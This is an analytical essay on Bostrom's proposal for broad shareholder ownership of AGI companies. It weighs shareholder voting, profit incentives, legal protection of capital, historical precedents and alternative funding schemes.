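For a more exact answer, the table sorts all twelve of Bostrom's provisions for AGI Corp, along with the keys that would let several countries switch off its data centres.

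| Provision | Status in late 2026 | What OGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange listing | Exists | OpenAI would join Anthropic and SpaceX |
| Several share classes | Exists | Some classes might be open only to certain countries |
| Host country's laws apply | Exists | Nothing |
| Wide ownership | Would be stronger | More people and public funds would own shares |
| Government help | Would be stronger | More subsidies, and limits on domestic competitors |
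| Company charter | Would be stronger | The board would meet more often and oversee more |
| Shares owned by charities | Would be stronger | Charities would own a "significant" part |
| Legal devices against seizure | Would be stronger | AI companies would copy oil and mining companies |
| Data centres abroad | Would be stronger | Their locations would be chosen to hinder seizure |
| Shares for rival states | New | Washington would invite investors it now discourages |
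| Buying up competitors | New | The government would waive antitrust law |
| Pledges against seizure | New | Leaders would make promises, ideally in laws and treaties |
| Keys held by several countries | New | Foreign governments could jointly stop American data centres |

Some of these could be classified differently. For instance, foreigners can already buy most listed American shares, but inviting a rival power to buy up to 20% of an AGI company would reverse current policy. If there are several leading companies, the proposal no longer includes government help or the purchase of competitors, so even less of it is new.

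OGI's lack of novelty matters only if Bostrom credits it with benefits that existing arrangements don't provide. Private funding and a quick start come from existing provisions. The hope of a less dangerous race depends on rival states buying shares, and investors' protection from seizure depends heavily on pledges and treaties, neither of which the United States has adopted. The industry has moved closer to wide ownership since Bostrom's first version because Anthropic and SpaceX went public. They did so to raise money and needed none of the new provisions. The critics are therefore right about what has happened so far, but the full proposal would require large changes in American policy.

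Another commenter suggested requiring AGI companies to list their shares, because private individuals otherwise find it hard to buy a significant stake. This would also be a new rule, since American law requires a company with 2,000 shareholders of record to publish accounts much as a listed company does, but doesn't require it to list. A listing requirement would now affect OpenAI most. It would also rule out Bostrom's compromise, in which a developer stays private and the public buys shares in a fund that owns part of it.

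### Shareholder primacy and votes by wealth

One commenter thought companies were unsuitable for developing AGI because of shareholder primacy, the principle that directors should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. Everyone's future might depend on the directors' decisions, but only shareholders could hold them to account, and competition would push them to value speed over safety. The commenter also thought it was arbitrary to let people control such a powerful technology because they could buy shares, since this favours wealth over wisdom or compassion.

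The law is less strict than this suggests. American courts rarely overrule directors who say that a costly decision will benefit the company in the long run. They intervene mainly when directors openly reject shareholders' financial interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the founders of the classified-ads website Craigslist had adopted to preserve its community-minded culture. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because they are public benefit corporations.

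The distribution of votes is harder to defend. Suppose releasing a model early would raise a company's share price by 10% and everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. A shareholder who would pay $10,000 to avoid that risk benefits only if she owns more than $100,000 of stock. If a thousand people own $10,000 each and ten people own $2 million each, the ten have two-thirds of the votes. They could approve the release even though it would leave 99% of the shareholders worse off.

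The ten might still vote against it, since each would gain $200,000 and a very rich person might pay more than that to avoid the extra risk. But people who own no shares would face the same danger and have no vote.

### Shareholders who want more than profit

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as they can within the rules of society. In his view, shareholders who care about other things can spend their dividends on them, and governments can deal with any harm. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that this works only if shareholders can undo the harm afterwards. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, which mass killers have used. Shareholders who worry about mass killings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart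 to stop selling the magazines. The argument is even stronger for an AI company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because shareholders can't undo the release by donating their dividends.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a company can choose a harmful course that brings extra profit *G* and does damage *D* to outsiders. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight *λ* between 0 (does not care) and 1 (counts it as much as money), and votes against the harmful course if

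*λ* > *G*/*D*.

The economists assume that someone who owns a millionth of the company feels responsible for a millionth of the damage, so the size of a person's shareholding does not affect how they vote. Without this assumption, the damage would far outweigh a small shareholder's dividends, and even slight concern for others would decide the vote.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion. Releasing a model without further tests has a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. After a disaster, the victims could recover at most the company's $1 trillion and would bear the other $19 trillion themselves. In billions of dollars, the shareholders' expected gain and the expected damage to others are

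*G* = 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 and *D* = 0.01 × 19,000 = 190.

Shareholders would vote for more tests only if they gave other people's losses at least 47% as much weight as their own money. If the release would add only $20 billion, the required weight would fall to about 5%. Moderately public-spirited shareholders might therefore insist on cheap precautions but reject expensive ones. The model also leaves out the possibility that shareholders expect to be among the victims, which would make them more careful.

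Conscience may also have little effect outside a vote. Hart and Zingales assume that people consider the harm a company does only when they feel responsible for the decision. Otherwise they will pay full price for its shares, so the harm doesn't lower the share price. In a vote, they act as if their own ballot will decide the result. Because Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, an outside shareholder can never cast the deciding one. In this model, the result therefore depends on how much the founders care about others.

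Spreading the votes more widely would give outside shareholders responsibility, but it would also expose the company to takeovers that founder control prevents. Suppose a bidder who plans to abandon safety tests offers $110 for each $100 share. A shareholder who prefers the careful company may still sell, because she expects the bid to succeed or fail whatever she does. If enough others reason the same way, the bidder wins control against the wishes of most shareholders.

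Hart and Zingales favour letting shareholders vote on company policy, partly because directors with broad ethical discretion might use it to serve themselves. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in support of measures that could reduce a company's market value. Average support for shareholder resolutions on these issues at American companies has since fallen sharply, so this evidence is now weaker.

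Shareholders who invest in many companies might restrain a race between them even if they care only about money. Suppose one developer can take $10 billion of profit from another by cutting its safety tests, which adds $1 billion to expected accident costs. An investor who owns only the first developer gains from this, but an investor who owns both loses. Bostrom suggests buying shares in every leading developer only as a way for investors to protect themselves, but doing so could also give them a reason to oppose such a race. They would have the same reason to oppose price cuts, however. Hart and Zingales warn that companies with the same owners might act like a monopoly without making an agreement that antitrust law could punish.

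### Profit pressure and insiders

Another commenter worried about how profit affects the people inside a company. People with scruples may leave or never join. Employees may come to believe what is good for business, or go along with it because they fear for their jobs. The commenter's examples included tobacco, fossil fuels, cryptocurrency and online gambling.

Tobacco is a useful test of OGI because the big American cigarette companies had many shareholders. Wide ownership did not stop these companies from deceiving the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, as a federal judge found in 2006. But the state-owned China National Tobacco Corporation makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, and the Chinese government depends on the revenue. This supports Bostrom's reply that companies are not the only organisations whose leaders abuse their positions. It also raises doubts about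 governments as regulators, because under OGI the host government would receive money from the companies it regulates, through taxes on their profits and possibly through shares.

In his reply, Bostrom also mentions tunnelling, in which insiders divert a company's wealth to themselves, for instance by selling its property cheaply to another firm they own. Founders who own 9% of a company and divert $1 billion from it lose $90 million as shareholders, for a net gain of $910 million. On this measure, they have slightly less reason to steal than an official or the director of a charity, who owns no part of the organisation and would gain the full $1 billion from a similar fraud.

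Theft also reduces the other shareholders' wealth, so they have a reason to look for it. They have much less reason to look for insiders who secretly train an AGI system to favour their own political party or obey their private orders, because this might cost the company nothing until the insiders used their power. The outside evaluators now starting work at Anthropic and OpenAI seem better placed than investors to discover it.

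One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper suggested that an AI company's first employees could take fixed salaries and no shares. Someone else asked why they would agree, since they usually approve the company's major decisions. The first participant answered that some people might want to protect themselves from financial temptation and prove to others that they had. But the participant thought power had corrupted Sam Altman even though he had taken no equity in OpenAI. Another idea was a contract in which one of the largest owners of AI companies would give up some power only if the others did the same. Owners would then not have to fear being the only one to make a sacrifice, but each would still have to want the result.

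### The present owners and democratic control

Wei Dai's objection to the founders' rewards has a political side. In his comment on Bostrom's paper, he noted with surprise how well OGI suits Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI and argues against slowing it down. Critics had often grouped Bostrom and Andreessen under the label TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements. Wei Dai had considered this grouping "totally crazy", but now thought it was worth answering, though perhaps still unfair.

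The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced that label. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that these movements have made AGI seem a natural goal, and that engineers should instead build systems for specific tasks, which they can test properly. On this view, Bostrom concedes too much by asking only who should own AGI, because this makes the companies' plans look like something the rest of the world must adapt to.

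The law professor Katharina Pistor's work on the legal basis of wealth offers a stronger argument for public control. *The Code of Capital* explains how law turns land, debts or ideas into capital. Contract, property, company and bankruptcy law give an asset some or all of four qualities: priority over competing claims, durability over time, universality (others must respect the claim) and convertibility into state money. In *Capital's global rule*, Pistor writes that capital "piggybacks on and at times hijacks" the state's power of coercion. Private lawyers do most of the legal work of turning assets into capital. She calls them the "true masters of the code of capital" in ProMarket's *The Secret Code of Capital and the Origin of Wealth Inequality*.

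Pistor writes about capital in general, but Bostrom's proposal fits her account closely. Shareholders' claims to AGI profits would have priority over those of workers who lost their jobs to it. Pledges and treaties would make the shareholders' claims durable against later governments, and foreign investors could enforce them in American courts. A stock exchange listing would make the claims convertible in a weaker sense, since shareholders could sell for cash but not at a guaranteed price. The state would strengthen the owners' position through law, and a later majority that wanted more for the public would have to break a promise or pay heavily. The New York Review of Books quotes Pistor's observation that the company form encourages risk-taking as well as broadening the investor base, so OGI would encourage risk-taking along with the broad ownership it aims for.

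Defenders of OGI could answer that investors do more than acquire legal claims. *The Political Economy of Private Law* points out that Pistor uses "wealth creation" sometimes to mean producing wealth and sometimes to mean owning assets durably. Investors in Anthropic's IPO supplied money for computers that would not otherwise exist. But much of the company's value comes from expected profits, which the law will assign to shareholders unless a government changes the rules.

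Bostrom answers complaints about unequal influence by asking "compared to what?" He thinks the fair comparison is with governance models that someone might really adopt, not with a world of perfectly friendly cooperation. He would welcome a better arrangement if one became possible, but wants a second-best option ready in case it doesn't. By his Gini comparison, a nationalised American project would be even more unequal. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic also gives reason to ask which officials would exercise public control.

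The comparison is a good answer to critics who offer no practical alternative, but it assumes that the feasible alternatives are fixed. The influential shareholders whom Bostrom expects to oppose nationalisation might also oppose milder forms of public control. If OGI succeeded, alternatives that seem unrealistic today would become even less realistic. Bostrom counts shareholder resistance as an advantage, so he can't also treat the weakness of the alternatives as independent of his model.

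Governments could protect investors and still keep the option of public ownership. Britain's Railway Regulation Act of 1844 let the state buy newly built lines after 21 years for 25 times their average annual profit. Parliament never used this power, but investors knew the terms in advance. A similar clause for AGI Corp could set a shorter period and a lower multiple. At a multiple of 15, buying the company would cost the public $1.5 trillion if it earned $100 billion a year. That would be a fair price for a steady business, though investors who expected rapid growth would probably want more.

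### Whether old institutions have faced such stakes

Bostrom also defends company law and property rights as tried and reliable. *The Equation of Human Unpredictability*, a commentary on his model, objects that the model expects people to coordinate and neglects greed, struggles for power and the failures of past attempts at global cooperation. The objection is unfair to most of the proposal, which deliberately relies on investors' greed. It is more convincing about the government's promise to leave the company alone, because the government would be most tempted to break that promise if AGI development succeeded.

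Company law has worked for millions of businesses, but very few of them mattered so much that a government would do almost anything to control them. The East India Company was one of those few. Its shareholders elected its directors in London, and by 1803 it ruled large parts of India with an army of about 200,000 men. Parliament gradually tightened its control, and the British Crown took over the Company's territories and army in 1858. The shareholders did well, receiving 10.5% a year from Indian revenues under an 1833 law until Parliament bought them out in 1874 at twice the stock's face value. The people the Company ruled had no votes in it, and it kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed at least a million people.

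The United States faced a similar choice when it entered the First World War. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways, one of the country's largest industries. The owners kept their shares, and Congress promised them annual payments based on the railways' average operating income in the three years before the takeover. The government returned the railways to their owners in March 1920.

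Both cases support Bostrom's claim that shareholders can expect payment even when the stakes are high. They give less reason to expect the company to stay independent, which OGI needs in order to have two veto points. The railway owners lost control for 26 months. If AI advanced from human level to far beyond it in that time, the government would have made every important decision before the owners regained control.

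An international AGI organisation would have no track record, so Bostrom's preference for existing law is still reasonable for the parts of OGI that rely on it. This argument does not extend to the new parts. Nobody has tested whether a rival power would trust shares in an American AGI company, or whether several countries could safely hold keys to its data centres.

### Restricting profits and paying for useful work

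The commenter who worried about the corrupting effect of profit suggested a different model, drawn from *AI for Humanity*, a book for business leaders by Ma, Ong and Tan (2024). In the commenter's version, governments would agree to restrict the ordinary ways AI developers make money, above all from systems that manipulate people or hold their attention for as long as possible. To slow the race to superintelligence, they would also limit profits from AI agents and impose a strict windfall clause, which would take a large part of any extraordinary profits. In return, they would offer contracts and prizes for socially useful work such as education and clean water. The commenter compared this to an international climate policy.

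The book seems to focus more on paying for good uses than on prohibiting bad ones. *Low Effort Review of AI for Humanity*, a LessWrong review, reports that the book calls for AI companies to "treat humanity as their customer", and for governments, charities and companies to change the whole industry's incentives together. The plan would begin with international summits and steer development towards AI that people can supervise and trust. The reviewer likes these ideas but complains about buzzwords and a tone that swings between advice on corporate profits and warnings about AI. In an October 2024 presentation, Ong called for an eighteenth United Nations development goal, supported by a partnership of governments, philanthropists and companies.

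Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, a third of it from chatbots designed to keep people talking. Governments ban that design and offer $20 billion a year for AI tutors that measurably improve children's reading in poor countries. The company could earn as much as before, and its engineers would work on teaching children instead of keeping users talking. But the payments to this one company would equal almost a tenth of the $212 billion that the main donor countries gave in official aid in 2024. Governments could pay less if they were willing to let the company's profits fall.

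Such payments have worked on a smaller scale. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to reward companies that supplied pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries at low prices. Economists who studied the scheme estimated that the vaccines saved about 700,000 lives. A buyer can count doses and check that a vaccine works. It is harder to measure whether an AI tutor has taught children to think, and companies would have a strong reason to improve the test scores they were paid for. Nobody yet knows how to measure whether a superintelligence would be safe, so governments could pay for safety research but could not reliably reward success.

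The comparison with climate policy has a similar weakness. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the same AI model can help one customer and harm another. Governments would therefore have to negotiate over particular uses, and a country that stayed out of an agreement could attract the companies' most profitable business. Governments could still start by paying for useful applications at home, which requires no treaty.

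This model would weaken the pressure to profit from harmful products, but it would not change who owns the companies or who holds voting rights. It would also make governments far more important as customers, so developers would find it harder to refuse demands like the Pentagon's. Dividing the contracts among several governments and charities would make it easier for a developer to refuse any one customer's demands.
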